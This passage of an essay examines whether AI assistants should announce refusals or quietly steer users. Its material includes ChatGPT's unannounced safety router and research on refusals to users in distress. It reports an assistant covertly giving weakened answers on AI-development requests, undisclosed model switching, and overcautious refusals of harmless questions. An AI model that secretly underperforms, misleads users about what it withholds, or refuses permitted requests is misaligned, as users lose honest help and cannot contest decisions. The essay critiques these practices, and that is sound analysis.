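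The same arithmetic applies to any detector of rare events. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If a detector caught 90% of these and wrongly flagged 1% of all other messages (both rates are invented), then in a million messages it would catch 450 of the 500 real cases and raise 9,995 false alarms, about 22 for every correct one. The router looks for a wider range of subjects, so it probably raises fewer false alarms for every correct one.

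False alarms may be acceptable in order to reach someone at risk, especially when they only lead to a more cautious reply. But users who don't know about the switch won't know to report a false alarm or rephrase their message, and may conclude that ChatGPT has become worse.

### What changed after the test

On 3 October, OpenAI wrote in its release notes that an updated GPT-5 Instant, the fast version of the model, now handled signs of distress as well as GPT-5 Thinking. The router would therefore start sending sensitive conversations to GPT-5 Instant if the user had chosen a non-reasoning model or GPT-5's automatic mode. The notes repeated that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. The change gave people faster answers, but it probably made the switch harder to notice, because a pause for reasoning had been one sign of it.

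Altman returned to the promise about adults later that month. Storyboard18's *OpenAI's Sam Altman clarifies "adult model" plans amid erotica backlash* reports that he admitted tighter rules had made ChatGPT "less useful/enjoyable to many users" and planned to allow more, including erotica, in December. OpenAI missed that date. Shrivastava, in *OpenAI reportedly delays release of 'Adult mode' in ChatGPT again*, describes a memo in which Altman told teams to concentrate on the core product instead.

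In March 2026 OpenAI postponed adult mode again, this time without setting a new date, but said it still believed in treating adults like adults. The mode still had no launch date in September, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). The reported plans don't suggest that adult mode would let people turn off the safety router, and Shrivastava expects safeguards for sensitive content to remain.

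OpenAI went ahead with separating adults from teenagers without giving adults the extra freedom. It introduced age prediction worldwide in January 2026, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT* reported that the system had identified some adults as teenagers. *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that in August OpenAI began trying to enrol all young users automatically in a stricter version of ChatGPT. An adult whom the system misjudges could now get a teenager's restrictions, a more literal form of the previous September's complaint.

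OpenAI did not announce a notice for safety switches within the 120 days, and its release notes up to August 2026 don't mention one. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), from late February, promises that adults will be able to name a trusted contact who receives a warning when the user may need support, but it doesn't mention the router. OpenAI may have added a label without announcing it. The published record also contains no way for adults to opt out.

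By then the original dispute was moot, because OpenAI had retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Wu counted more posts around the retirement than around the confirmation of routing. OpenAI has also developed a method that doesn't depend on changing models, in which it writes short "safety summaries" of earlier high-risk conversations. OpenAI says ChatGPT uses these only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. If such a summary makes ChatGPT more careful in a later conversation, the user may find nothing in that conversation to explain the change.

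### Notices for other flagged requests

OpenAI does tell users about a switch in Codex, its coding assistant. When it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it added software that monitors for suspicious cybersecurity activity and passes risky requests to GPT-5.2, a less capable model. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says that the command-line version of Codex would show a message when this happened and that other versions would follow within days, so the switching began before every user could see a notice. Vaughan's *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026) says that by the end of April, users could see the notice in the command-line version or the app, and developers could find the answering model's name in their logs.

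Codex users who do legitimate security work, such as penetration testing (authorized attacks on a system to find its weaknesses), can also verify their identity to regain access to the stronger model. OpenAI has announced nothing similar for ChatGPT, so an adult talking about a divorce can't verify their identity to keep using the model they chose.

Anthropic tried both approaches in Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026. Its safeguards passed risky cybersecurity and biology requests to a weaker model and notified the user. For requests about developing advanced AI models, Fable 5 gave a deliberately weakened answer without telling the user. According to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026), Anthropic had disclosed this weakening in a paragraph of a 319-page safety report and expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

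In this case, the product gave users partial answers without telling them, which is the kind of disguised, watered-down work that Anthropic's constitution forbids. AI researchers reacted angrily, including some who usually side with Anthropic on safety. Anthropic apologized the next day and said it would make the safeguard visible.

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's explanation, which contains the best case for concealment in either company's published statements. Anthropic argued that attackers can probe visible safeguards, because each notice shows which wording triggered the block, so a company needs time to make them robust. Invisible safeguards can be narrower and affect fewer innocent requests, and using them let Anthropic release the model sooner. Anthropic concluded that this was the wrong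 trade-off and that users should know which safeguards exist and why. It also warned that people might see more false alarms after the change. Willison welcomed the visibility but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

Anthropic now shows a message when Claude switches models and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that users can also turn off automatic switching. If they do, the safeguard still blocks the request, but the conversation pauses so that they can reword the message or send it to a weaker model. In effect, users choose between an announced redirection and an explicit refusal. The same applies to Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* promises that all such switches are transparent.

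| | ChatGPT's safety router | Codex | Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets it off | Sensitive or emotional messages | Suspicious cybersecurity activity | Certain cybersecurity, biology and AI-development requests |
| What the user learns | The active model's name, on request | A notice in the product | A notice, and a label on the answer |
| How long it lasts | One message at a time | One request, or every request from a flagged account | The rest of the conversation, unless the user switches back |
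| The user's options | No opt-out announced | Verify identity | Switch back, or turn off automatic switching |

The security argument for not notifying users is strongest for cybersecurity and biology, where an attacker could learn from each notice, but both companies give notice there anyway. The argument is weaker for the ChatGPT router, which mainly protects the person writing. Some users would reword their messages to avoid the switch, but they can already find out when ChatGPT has switched by asking it.

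OpenAI could still argue that a notice might hurt someone in distress by revealing that a system had flagged their message. A label naming the model, like the one on Claude's answers, would avoid saying so directly, though regular users would soon learn what it meant.

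## Declining when the user is in distress

A refusal could upset someone in distress far more than a notice about switching models would. A person who has spent the evening telling a chatbot about a bereavement may take "I can't continue this conversation" to mean that they said something shameful, or that nobody wants to listen. Defenders of unannounced steering have to show that explicit refusals are harmful in themselves. If they are, the harm should be easiest to find among users in distress.

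In *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, Ni and Yang (2025) use the term "abrupt refusal secondary harm" for the psychological damage a chatbot can cause when its safety rules cut off an emotional conversation without any transition. The harm is secondary because it comes from the safeguard rather than from the person's original distress. Their main example is an anonymized post on RedNote, a Chinese social network. The writer had felt complete empathy from a chatbot until an automated warning about trauma and self-harm interrupted the conversation, and afterwards felt helpless and alone.

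Ni and Yang explain the reaction with attachment theory, which first described the bond between infants and their caregivers and now covers adult relationships too. Therapists consider it unethical to end treatment suddenly, partly because this can revive a patient's earlier experiences of rejection. Ni and Yang accept that a chatbot isn't a therapist, since it shares no goals with the user and has no professional accountability. But people confide in it and trust it in similar ways, so Ni and Yang expect a sudden ending to hurt in similar ways. They also point out that a clinician who overrides a patient's wishes in a crisis usually stays with the patient.

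This idea is plausible but has little direct evidence behind it. Ni and Yang posted the paper as a preprint without peer review and describe it as a framework for others to test. Ni also founded a company that works on AI in education and mental health, though the paper states that the framework doesn't promote any product.

### What users and professionals reported

In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked people directly about such refusals. They defined a refusal as any reply that does not engage with a request in the way the user would expect, which covers both a flat no and a quiet change of topic.

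In August 2025 they surveyed 53 people in the United States. Of these, 32 used chatbots for mental health support, such as therapy-like conversations, coaching or companionship. The other 21 were professionals, mostly therapists, psychologists and psychiatrists. Participants read scenarios that the team had put together from news articles and Reddit posts, and rated how harmful or helpful each refusal would be on a seven-point scale, where 4 was neutral.

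Professionals gave an average rating of 4.07 and users 3.64. Across both groups, participants rated the short-term effect, over the first minutes or hours, at 3.49 and the long-term effect at 4.07. On average, they expected refusals to be unpleasant at first and roughly neutral later, which is milder than Ni and Yang's account suggests. But users' ratings varied widely, and some expected much worse. Participants were judging refusals given to other people, and could only guess at the long-term effect. Only 13 of the 32 users had been refused themselves.

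The team then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals for 40 to 60 minutes each. Users described their own experiences, and professionals discussed cases from the survey. These interviews are the more valuable part of the study, though they can't show how common any reaction is. Participants volunteered, and the researchers asked them all to comment on six design ideas, which may have influenced their recommendations.

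Some of the hurt came from attachments formed long before the refusal. One man had learned from newspaper articles and friends to think of ChatGPT as a friend, and was furious when it limited what he could talk about with it. A woman with a disability used a chatbot to save her energy for the people in her life, and had begun to confide in it after a parent's death. Even a man who thought of the chatbot as a tool felt "kind of betrayed" when it wouldn't help him in an online quarrel.

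Both the users and the professionals wanted chatbots to explain their limits before a conversation becomes personal. One professional tells all her patients, before they confide in her, that she must act if she believes they are likely to kill themselves. A chatbot could explain its limits in the same way, and a later refusal would be less surprising. Another professional suggested something like a medicine label, with warning signs that the tool has begun to do harm. But people may not take such explanations in. One user, complaining about advice to see a doctor, remarked that almost nobody with a three-day headache follows the instruction on the packet.

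Several refusals came from misunderstandings. A man in his late sixties or older mentioned that a single drink now made him tired, and the chatbot said it couldn't give medical advice and that he should see a doctor. He stopped feeling safe and began to wonder what would happen to the things he had told it. ChatGPT told a woman who was thinking about ritual uses of a prayer that it couldn't break curses for her.

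Both wanted the chatbot to ask what the user meant before it declined. The professionals described doing this in their own work. In one case from the survey, a user asked where to find methamphetamine. A therapist said she would ask what the person hoped to get from it, since the reason might be unexpected, such as a landlord who would accept the drug as rent. Another professional said she assesses suicidal thoughts by asking whether the person has a plan, has the means to carry it out and has attempted suicide before.

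A clarifying question would prevent some needless refusals, such as the one given to the adult who asked about a water fast. It helps less when someone is willing to lie, and users in the study recognized that companies have to guard against such people. But most of the risk in these conversations falls on the user, who has less reason to lie than a fraudster does.

### Disguised refusals and hotline messages

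Participants distinguished hard refusals, such as "I'm sorry, I can't help with that", from soft ones, in which the chatbot changes the subject. Hard refusals made some users feel ashamed or blamed, and one woman thought they sounded like a message from a corporation. This supports the view that an explicit refusal can itself be hurtful.

The woman who had confided in a chatbot after her parent's death said that soft refusals might feel gentler to newcomers, but that regular users learn to spot the stock phrases in a seemingly warm reply. She called this "camouflage" and said it spoiled the voice that was supposed to support her. She came to prefer hard refusals, although the first one made her feel awful, because she could at least tell that something she wrote had triggered a rule.

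This is one person's opinion, but it helps explain why participants in Zheng and colleagues' experiment, who each saw only one unannounced partial answer, liked it better than an open refusal. Someone who returns to the same assistant every night has many chances to notice the pattern, and may then start to wonder whether its other sympathetic replies are also a way of avoiding the subject.

Being open didn't make a refusal painless, however, and users wanted the chatbot to attribute the limit to itself, not to something they had done. One user praised Replika, a companion app, for saying that it was still learning how to talk about a topic. This is kind, but it would be false if the company had simply decided that the app shouldn't discuss the topic. Ni and Yang propose an equally gentle sentence that avoids this problem: "These limits are about how I'm designed, not about you."

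Many refusals end with advice to seek professional help, and people's reactions depended on what help they could get. The man who had been furious with ChatGPT later decided it had been right to send him elsewhere. He lives ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre. The woman with a disability was wary of 988, the US crisis line, because she feared a call could bring the police to her door. Tang and colleagues note that US crisis lines can trace a caller's location and send officers when they believe someone is in immediate danger. She was also distressed when a chatbot suggested a walk outside, which took no account of her disability.

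The professionals still mostly supported referrals. They didn't trust a chatbot to handle a crisis, and thought the risk of a bad reply outweighed the risk that someone would feel abandoned. But one said that a crisis number alone could make people feel that the AI was "hanging up on them". She would ask which of two services the person was more likely to use, because making a choice reminds people that they still have some control.

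The professionals' argument strongly supports giving the number, but it is a much weaker reason to give only the number, since a chatbot can refer someone to a crisis line and still respond to what they wrote. The law may encourage companies to do the minimum. California's SB 243, passed in 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to refer users to crisis lines if they express suicidal thoughts, and to report on these referrals. Tang and colleagues worry that such rules will favour standard messages that are easy to defend in court.

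### A refusal in stages

Ni and Yang suggest replacing the abrupt refusal with a gradual one, which they call the Compassionate Completion Standard. It takes ideas from several kinds of psychotherapy, especially from the ways therapists repair a damaged relationship with a patient. In outline, the chatbot would:

1. Explain, when a conversation turns to emotional support, that it has safety rules and will say so if one applies.
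2. Slow the conversation down at a sign of risk, without ending it, and acknowledge what the person is feeling.
3. Say in plain language that a safety rule may limit the topic, and ask how that feels to hear.
4. Offer two to four safe options, such as a calming exercise, a message to someone they trust or a plan for calling a helpline.
5. Take responsibility for the limit, work on the chosen option with the person and check that it suits them.
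6. Sum up what they have done together and explain how they can continue later.

This is an announced redirection spread over several messages. It addresses most of the complaints Tang and colleagues heard, because the person learns about the limit, hears that it isn't their fault and gets a choice of what to do next.

The main weakness is the delay. The chatbot flags the risk internally in the second step but doesn't mention the rule until the third, and then says only that the rule "might" apply. Someone with an urgent question could receive two or three sympathetic messages without learning that the chatbot won't answer it. During that time, the method works like unannounced steering. Stating the limit in the same message as the sympathy would easily fix this.

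Ni and Yang also acknowledge that gentler steps might lengthen a dangerous conversation and so increase the risk, and they ask for randomized trials to test this. Their final step may harm some people too. Its sample wording encourages the user to come back and build on their progress, which is good advice from a counsellor but could deepen an unhealthy attachment to a chatbot.

### OpenAI's figures

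In October 2025, OpenAI described how an updated GPT-5 handled conversations involving unhealthy attachment, suicide and self-harm, or psychosis and mania, in which people may lose touch with reality or become dangerously overexcited. More than 170 clinicians wrote ideal replies, rated the models' replies or advised on the approach. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies in each area and used them to train the model and measure its progress.

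| | Psychosis and mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users whose conversations show signs of it | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Fall in substandard replies in real use, compared with the earlier GPT-5 | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
| Fall in undesired replies as judged by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Automated test score, earlier GPT-5 | 27% | 77% | 50% |
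| Automated test score, updated GPT-5 | 92% | 91% | 97% |

The shares of users are small, but ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in July 2025, according to Ni and Yang, so 0.15% would be about a million people a week.

OpenAI produced all these figures by measuring replies against its own guides. It doesn't give the starting rates for real use, so readers can't tell whether a 65% fall leaves many poor replies or very few. For suicide and self-harm, it attributes the improvement to additional safeguards as well as the new model. The automated tests used conversations that OpenAI chose because models tended to handle them badly, so a score of 91% doesn't mean that 9% of ordinary replies fail.

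The clinicians' ratings are better evidence than the automated scores because clinicians have relevant training. Their ratings covered about 1,800 replies and showed smaller gains, although they used a different model for comparison. Pairs of clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable in only 71% to 77% of cases.

OpenAI describes good replies as recognizing distress, calming the conversation and guiding people towards help, but doesn't mention telling users what the model won't do. In one of its two sample replies, the model openly and kindly contradicts a frightened user who writes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. It tells them this can't happen, suggests calming exercises and people to contact, and asks which part is most frightening. That user hadn't asked for anything the model had to refuse, however, and OpenAI gives no sample reply to a person who mentions suicide.

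OpenAI promised to add emotional reliance and non-suicidal emergencies to its standard tests for later models. It also warned that later results might not be directly comparable with these.

### Declining without judging

A reply can follow a safety policy and still make someone feel worse about themselves. In the audit by Li and colleagues, self-harm refusals had the most sympathy and apologies of any category, yet about 40% of them still called the request wrong. Li and colleagues cite two systematic reviews on shame and self-harm, and argue that moral criticism could deepen the distress of people who already blame themselves.

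They compare this result with NICE's *Self-harm* (2022), citing the guideline's emphasis on non-judgemental attitudes. NICE advises the health service in England, and the guideline covers anyone who has intentionally injured or poisoned themselves, whatever the apparent purpose. It is written for professionals, and even they don't have to follow every recommendation, so a chatbot that ignores it breaks no rule.

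The 40% figure is probably a little too high, since it includes refusals that only call the act harmful, which a caring friend might also do. But models can easily avoid judging the user. Instead of saying "Glorifying self-harm is wrong," which criticizes the person, a model can set the same limit and give a reason by saying "I won't help with this, because you could be badly hurt."

### A reply that declines and stays

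Suppose that a man has been telling an assistant about losing his job. Late in the evening he writes that his family would be better off without him, and asks for help with a goodbye letter to his sister. The assistant could reply:

"I won't help write a goodbye letter, because it sounds like you may be thinking of ending your life. You haven't done anything wrong by telling me. Losing your job has clearly hit you hard, and we can keep talking about it. Are you in danger of acting on this tonight? If you are, please call emergency services, or call or text 988 if you're in the US. I can also help you write to your sister now to tell her how bad things are and ask her to come over. Which would be easier to start with?"

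The first sentence states the limit and the reason for it, so he doesn't have to guess. The mention of his job shows that the reply is about him. The question about tonight is one a clinician would ask, and the choice at the end follows the therapist's advice to let people decide. The alternative is close to what he wanted, since he was already trying to say something to his sister.

A bare hotline message would be "I can't help with that. If you are in crisis, call or text 988." It is open about the refusal and quick to read, which matters if he is in immediate danger. But it doesn't acknowledge anything he has said or offer him anything else to do if he is afraid to call, and it may feel to him like one more refusal.

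With vague steering, the assistant might reply, "Writing can be a good way to work through difficult feelings. You could start a journal, or take a walk and notice what's around you." This sounds friendlier than the hotline message but is much worse, because he can't tell whether the assistant understood that he was talking about dying, and the reply gives him no one to contact. An unannounced partial answer, such as general tips on writing a heartfelt letter to a relative, would be worse still, because it would help him write the goodbye.

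The fuller reply has its own difficulties. If he says he is in danger tonight, the assistant can't go to him, which is why one professional in the study by Tang and colleagues wanted chatbots to arrange for a person to call back. He may also ask for the letter again. Tang and colleagues point out that current designs give little guidance on what to do when users persist, and repeating the same sympathetic paragraph would soon sound scripted. The assistant would do better to restate the limit briefly and respond to whatever he has added. It also has to honor its offer to keep talking, and a router that passes his next message to a noticeably more formal model would undermine that offer.

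### What people do afterwards

OpenAI and its clinicians rated replies, Li and colleagues analysed text, and Ni and Yang proposed a method without testing it. None of these works measured whether people sought help, left the conversation or came to harm after a particular kind of refusal.

Tang and colleagues' evidence consists only of a few people's recollections. The man who had been angry with ChatGPT came to accept its advice and wished he had listened sooner. Another user understood that the software's response was meant to be safe, but still felt that nobody could help him. The woman who had asked about prayer switched to Google's Gemini, which she found less deep but which would guide her. If a safeguard leads people to switch chatbots, it may not protect them at all.

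The first man would have given the refusal a terrible score that evening and a good one later. Ratings collected straight after a refusal, such as those in Zheng and colleagues' experiment, therefore can't settle what is best for people in distress.

A trial could randomly assign people to different wordings of the same refusal and ask them some days later how they were and whether they had contacted anyone. Researchers couldn't ethically give suicidal people a reply they believed to be worse, but they could compare a short refusal and referral with a longer one when clinicians disagree about which is better. Companies can easily count how many conversations end after a refusal, but that count doesn't show whether the reply helped, because someone who stops writing may have given up or may have phoned a relative.

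## Does unannounced steering wrong the user?

Even if unannounced steering upset people less than a refusal, it could still wrong them. Critics argue that it misleads users, takes a choice away from them and disrespects them. Each objection has a reasonable reply, but the replies fit some requests much better than others.

### What an incomplete answer implies

A reply can mislead people without containing a false sentence. In eCampusOntario's *Chapter 8*, a textbook chapter on how people use language in context, Aya asks Bo whether Raj fed the cat and cleaned the litterbox. Bo replies that Raj fed the cat, and Aya concludes that he didn't clean the litterbox.

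The philosopher Paul Grice explained inferences like this one in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). Listeners assume that a speaker is cooperating, which means telling the truth, keeping to the point, speaking clearly and giving as much information as the conversation requires. If Raj had done both jobs, a cooperative Bo would have mentioned both.

An assistant's user can draw the same kind of conclusion. Suppose the adult asks how to get through a seven-day water fast and what to watch for. The assistant mentions hunger, headaches and tiredness but leaves out how to start eating again, because its rules treat that as part of a fasting plan. The adult may conclude that the first meal needs no special care, but eating again too quickly after a long fast can be dangerous.

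Grice's theory also suggests why a user who notices a thin answer may assume the assistant doesn't know more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* entry, these rules of conversation often conflict, and a speaker may have to choose between saying less than the listener wants and making a claim without enough evidence. A listener can therefore still believe that a speaker who gives a thin answer is cooperating.

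A speaker can honestly hold something back by saying so. In teaching notes on Grice, S. Marc Cohen (2008) distinguishes quietly violating a rule of conversation from opting out of it. The University of Edinburgh's *Implicature* course notes give "I am not at liberty to say any more" as an example of opting out. An assistant that states its refusal opts out in this way, so the user knows that something is missing, whereas one that gives an unannounced partial answer quietly violates the rule, and the user may not know.

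The complaint applies only when a person asks for something specific, as the car owner did about thefts, and the assistant deliberately withholds it.

The fact that every answer leaves something out doesn't excuse a deliberate omission, though defenders of unannounced steering might argue that it does. Some defenders of nudges argue similarly that a cafeteria manager has to put some food at eye level. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the counterexample of a crowded subway car. Passengers can't avoid bumping into each other, but this doesn't entitle a man on his way to a job interview to shove a rival out of the door. An assistant that omits dangerous detail has a much better motive than he does, but the omission has to be justified by that motive.

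### Whether misleading is better than lying

A company could also point out that its assistant said nothing false. The philosopher Jennifer Saul distinguishes lying from misleading on this basis. According to a review of her book *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she holds that people lie when they say something they believe to be false in a setting where they vouch for its truth. Her example of misleading is Bill Clinton's statement about Monica Lewinsky, "There is no improper relationship." If the relationship was over by then, the statement was true, but it invited people to believe there had never been one.

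In *Just go ahead and lie*, Saul argues that misleading someone is, other things being equal, morally no better than lying to them, and that people who feel they have to deceive someone usually might as well lie.

One argument against Saul is that listeners who are misled share the responsibility, because they drew the false conclusion themselves. She answers that a mugger is just as guilty when the victim carelessly walked through a dangerous area with a bulging wallet. The reviewer doubts the comparison, because a misled person has to form a belief, while a mugging victim need not do anything.

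Webber (2023) thinks that lying is generally worse than misleading, but he also describes Clea Rees's argument that misleading is worse. In her view, a liar exploits only the listener's trust in what the speaker says, while a misleader also exploits trust in what the speaker implies.

This debate does little to excuse companies, because misleading someone can be wrong even if Webber is right. It is also harder to blame the listener when the speaker is an AI assistant. People ask it about subjects they don't know well, and companies train it to sound helpful and thorough, so a beginner who takes its answer as complete has hardly been careless.

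Perhaps nobody at the company meant to mislead anyone, but the philosopher Michael Klenk's account of manipulation doesn't require that intention. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes it, a manipulator influences someone without caring whether the method reveals good reasons to that person. A company comes close to this if it rewards its model for leaving things out and never checks what users then believe.

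### Tact that both people understand

The best reply to the charge that unannounced steering misleads the user is that people tactfully change the subject all the time. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen counts much of this everyday tact as manipulation, such as calming someone's insecurities so that a conversation goes well. He concludes that manipulation isn't typically bad, because people could hardly get along without it.

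But this kind of tact usually works because the other person understands it. In another example from the University of Edinburgh notes, someone is asked whether they took a course and liked it, and replies, "Well, I took it." The omission is so obvious that the listener learns what the speaker thought of the course. Bo also leaves out half the answer in his reply about the cat, but Aya can't tell whether he did so on purpose.

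Some unannounced steering by assistants, such as the maths tutor's hint in OpenAI's Model Spec, is as easy to notice as the remark about the course. But the partial answers in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues were meant to look cooperative. Friends also give clues by pausing or changing their tone, whereas a chatbot writes its evasions as fluently as its answers.

Philosophers also discuss a case where misleading someone seems merciful. A dying woman asks her doctor whether her son is well. The doctor saw him the day before, when he was fine, but knows he has since been killed. Many people would forgive the doctor for replying, "I saw him yesterday and he was fine." If the doctor declined to answer, the woman would probably guess the truth. An assistant seldom has this excuse, because saying "I won't write a fasting plan" reveals only that it has a rule against writing one.

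### What the user can no longer choose

Users who don't know that the assistant has declined can't easily contest the decision. Cass Sunstein's definition of manipulation helps explain why this matters. In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2016), he calls an action manipulative if it doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflective and deliberate choice. In *These Are the Silent Manipulations Most People Don’t Notice*, he includes hiding crucial information among the methods of manipulation.

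The philosopher Joseph Raz distinguishes coercion, which interferes with a person's options, from manipulation, which distorts the way they reach a decision. In the water fast case, an explicit refusal removes an option, since the adult can't get the plan from this assistant, but it doesn't affect their judgment about what to do next. An unannounced partial answer removes the same option and also affects that judgment, because the adult, not knowing the plan was withheld, may stop looking for it.

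Repeated vagueness also resembles what Sunstein calls sludge, which is needless difficulty meant to discourage people from doing something. If the assistant answers each more precise question about fasting with another general paragraph, the adult may eventually give up without learning that the assistant was never going to write the plan.

Some philosophers don't define manipulation as hidden influence. Most people would call nagging and guilt trips manipulative, even though they are easy to notice, so an announced redirection can be manipulative too. For example, an assistant could openly refuse to write the fasting plan and then exaggerate the dangers of fasting, or tell the adult to think of their poor family. An assistant that states its refusal must also be honest in the rest of its reply.

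A defender could also appeal to the philosopher Anne Barnhill, who defines manipulation as typically working against the person's own interest. On that definition, steering someone away from a dangerous fast may not be manipulation. But the objection would apply whether or not we call it manipulation, because an adult can resent someone who hid a decision from them for their own good.

Anthropic defends its hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5 by arguing that open refusals help people who mean harm find wordings that work. A similar argument is the best reply to the complaint about choice. When the possible harm to others is severe, a company may reasonably decide that withholding this help matters more than openness.

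Hiding a refusal has limited value even against people with harmful plans. Companies publish many of their rules, so an open refusal often confirms what people could already have read. Someone with a harmful plan also tends to know what information they need and will notice when it is missing. A beginner with an innocent question is less likely to notice, so a vague answer may mislead more innocent users than harmful ones.

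The reply is weaker still for the adult asking about a fast, who puts nobody else at risk.

### The comparison with dementia care

Sunstein says manipulation insults people's dignity and fails to respect their autonomy. Many people who accept this still approve of unannounced redirection in dementia care. A woman with advanced dementia may ask when her husband is coming home, although he died ten years ago. If a carer corrects her, she may hear the news as if for the first time, and an hour later she may ask again. Carers often ask her to talk about him instead, or suggest a cup of tea. Families and professionals disagree about outright lies, but gentle redirection is common.

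The carer has good grounds for doing this. The woman can't remember the truth long enough to use it, and the carer knows both her and her diagnosis. Her family and doctors can also find out how the carer handles these questions and object if they disagree.

An assistant that receives a question about fasting has none of these grounds. It usually knows little about the person, and an unusual or foolish diet isn't a sign of dementia. In England, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires people who make decisions for others to assume that an adult can decide for themselves unless there is proof that they can't, and an unwise decision doesn't count as proof. The Act wasn't written for chatbots, but unannounced steering reverses its assumption by treating every user as unable to cope with the truth.

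Defenders can reply that an assistant can't tell who is vulnerable. A carer can be open with one patient and gentle with another, while an assistant has to respond to thousands of similar messages from strangers, some of whom have eating disorders. This is a serious argument for not writing the plan, since a detailed plan could hurt the people it can't identify.

An open refusal can make people feel ashamed, as Tang and colleagues heard, but that is a weak argument for hiding it, because an evasion can also do harm. If someone with an eating disorder gets a cheerful seven-day menu of light meals instead of a refusal, the menu could itself be harmful. It also gives them no sign that their question was worrying, so they have less reason to talk about it.

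More important concerns can still outweigh dignity. Philosophers commonly hold that manipulation is wrong unless something outweighs or cancels the objection. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, an interrogator manipulates a terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. Even the interrogator should use an honest method if it would work as well. The case for unannounced steering therefore depends heavily on whether people still accept redirection when they know about it.

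### Whether steering works when people know about it

The philosopher Luc Bovens wrote that nudges typically "work best in the dark". Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues tested this in *Warning*, using hypothetical forms on which people state what treatment they would want near the end of life. The participants were Carnegie Mellon University alumni and New York Times readers, aged about 50 on average.

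Each form came with answers already ticked, which participants could change. On some forms the ticked answers favoured prolonging life, and on others they favoured comfort. The team told some participants about the ticked answers beforehand and others only afterwards. It also told them that other people had received the opposite answers, so that nobody would take the ticked answers as a recommendation. Everyone then filled in a second form with nothing ticked.

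The table shows how often participants chose comfort, averaged over five treatments such as dialysis and feeding tubes.

| | Comfort ticked | Prolonging life ticked | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First form, not yet told | 46.9% | 30.2% | 16.7 |
| First form, told beforehand | 50.7% | 41.2% | 9.5 |
| Second form, told after the first | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11.0 |

The effect survived the warning, as Loewenstein and colleagues stress, but the warning may have cut it by about two-fifths. Among forewarned participants, the effect was statistically significant only for dialysis and for the average of the five treatments. In the last row, people still leaned towards what they had first seen, even after learning about the ticked answers and choosing again on a blank form. This matters for companies that might prefer to steer people quietly and tell them later.

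The ticked answers did not affect participants' choice of an overall goal of care. More than three-quarters chose comfort, whichever form they received. People with settled views were hard to steer. An adult who has already decided to fast may be just as hard to steer, whether or not the assistant announces what it is doing.

David Hagmann, one of the researchers, said in a Carnegie Mellon University news release that policymakers could use such nudges without ethical concerns only if the default was best for the individual. An assistant that suggests lighter meals to someone fasting for religious reasons doesn't meet that condition.

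Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues ran a similar test with real money in *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?* They gave 214 students in Rotterdam €10 each and asked how much they would give to a fund that buys and retires carbon emission permits. Most groups saw a suggested gift of €8. One of these groups read that the suggestion might influence their decision, another that it was meant to encourage higher contributions, and a third read both.

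The suggestion raised contributions even when students knew its purpose, but the result was inconclusive for students who read only that it might influence them. Contributions didn't differ significantly among the groups that saw the suggestion, but each of the five groups had only about 43 students, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

Bruns and colleagues also looked for reactance, the urge to resist a threat to one's freedom to choose. They found no evidence that it changed how students responded to the disclosures. But they cite other research in which some people seemed to do the opposite of what a nudge encouraged, presumably in protest.

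Michaelsen (2024), in *Transparency and nudging*, reviewed the experiments to date and found that disclosure almost never made nudges less effective. One exception was a study in which disclosure reduced the share of people giving part of a 50-cent bonus to charity from 62% to 50%. Disclosure also weakened a nudge towards luxury features in a flat and another towards a risky lottery. Michaelsen speculates that the effect of disclosure depends largely on whether the nudge fits people's own values and interests.

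He also warns against relying too heavily on these results. In several studies, at most about half of participants could answer a simple question about the disclosure. The choices were mostly hypothetical or low-stakes, and the nudges usually came from the researcher, whom participants may have wanted to please. A nudge can still work after it is disclosed because people don't mind it, or because they never took the disclosure in. People could also miss an assistant's notice if it appears in small grey type below the reply.

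People can think worse of whoever set a nudge when they learn about it only afterwards, as happened in two of the experiments Michaelsen reviews. Something similar happened on a larger scale when subscribers discovered ChatGPT's unannounced switch to a more cautious model.

These experiments tested pre-ticked answers, the placement of products and messages about what other people do, not conversations with an AI assistant. The nudges also left people free to take the other option, whereas an assistant that declines to write a plan withholds it. That gives people more reason to resist, and the frustration in Zheng and colleagues' ratings suggests that some would. The experiments therefore show that nudges can still work when people are told about them, but they don't show that a user who reads "I won't write a fasting plan" will still cook the lentil soup.

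*To follow or not to follow the herd?* (Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and Kantorowicz, 2021) uses disclosure to test whether a nudge is legitimate. People who keep following a nudge after learning about it probably don't object to it, but a nudge that works only while hidden is illegitimate. By this test, if users accept an alternative only because they don't know the assistant has declined their request, they probably don't want it. The test is slightly too strict, because an annoyed person may reject good advice, but it requires those who want to keep the refusal hidden to justify doing so.

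### How the water fast might turn out

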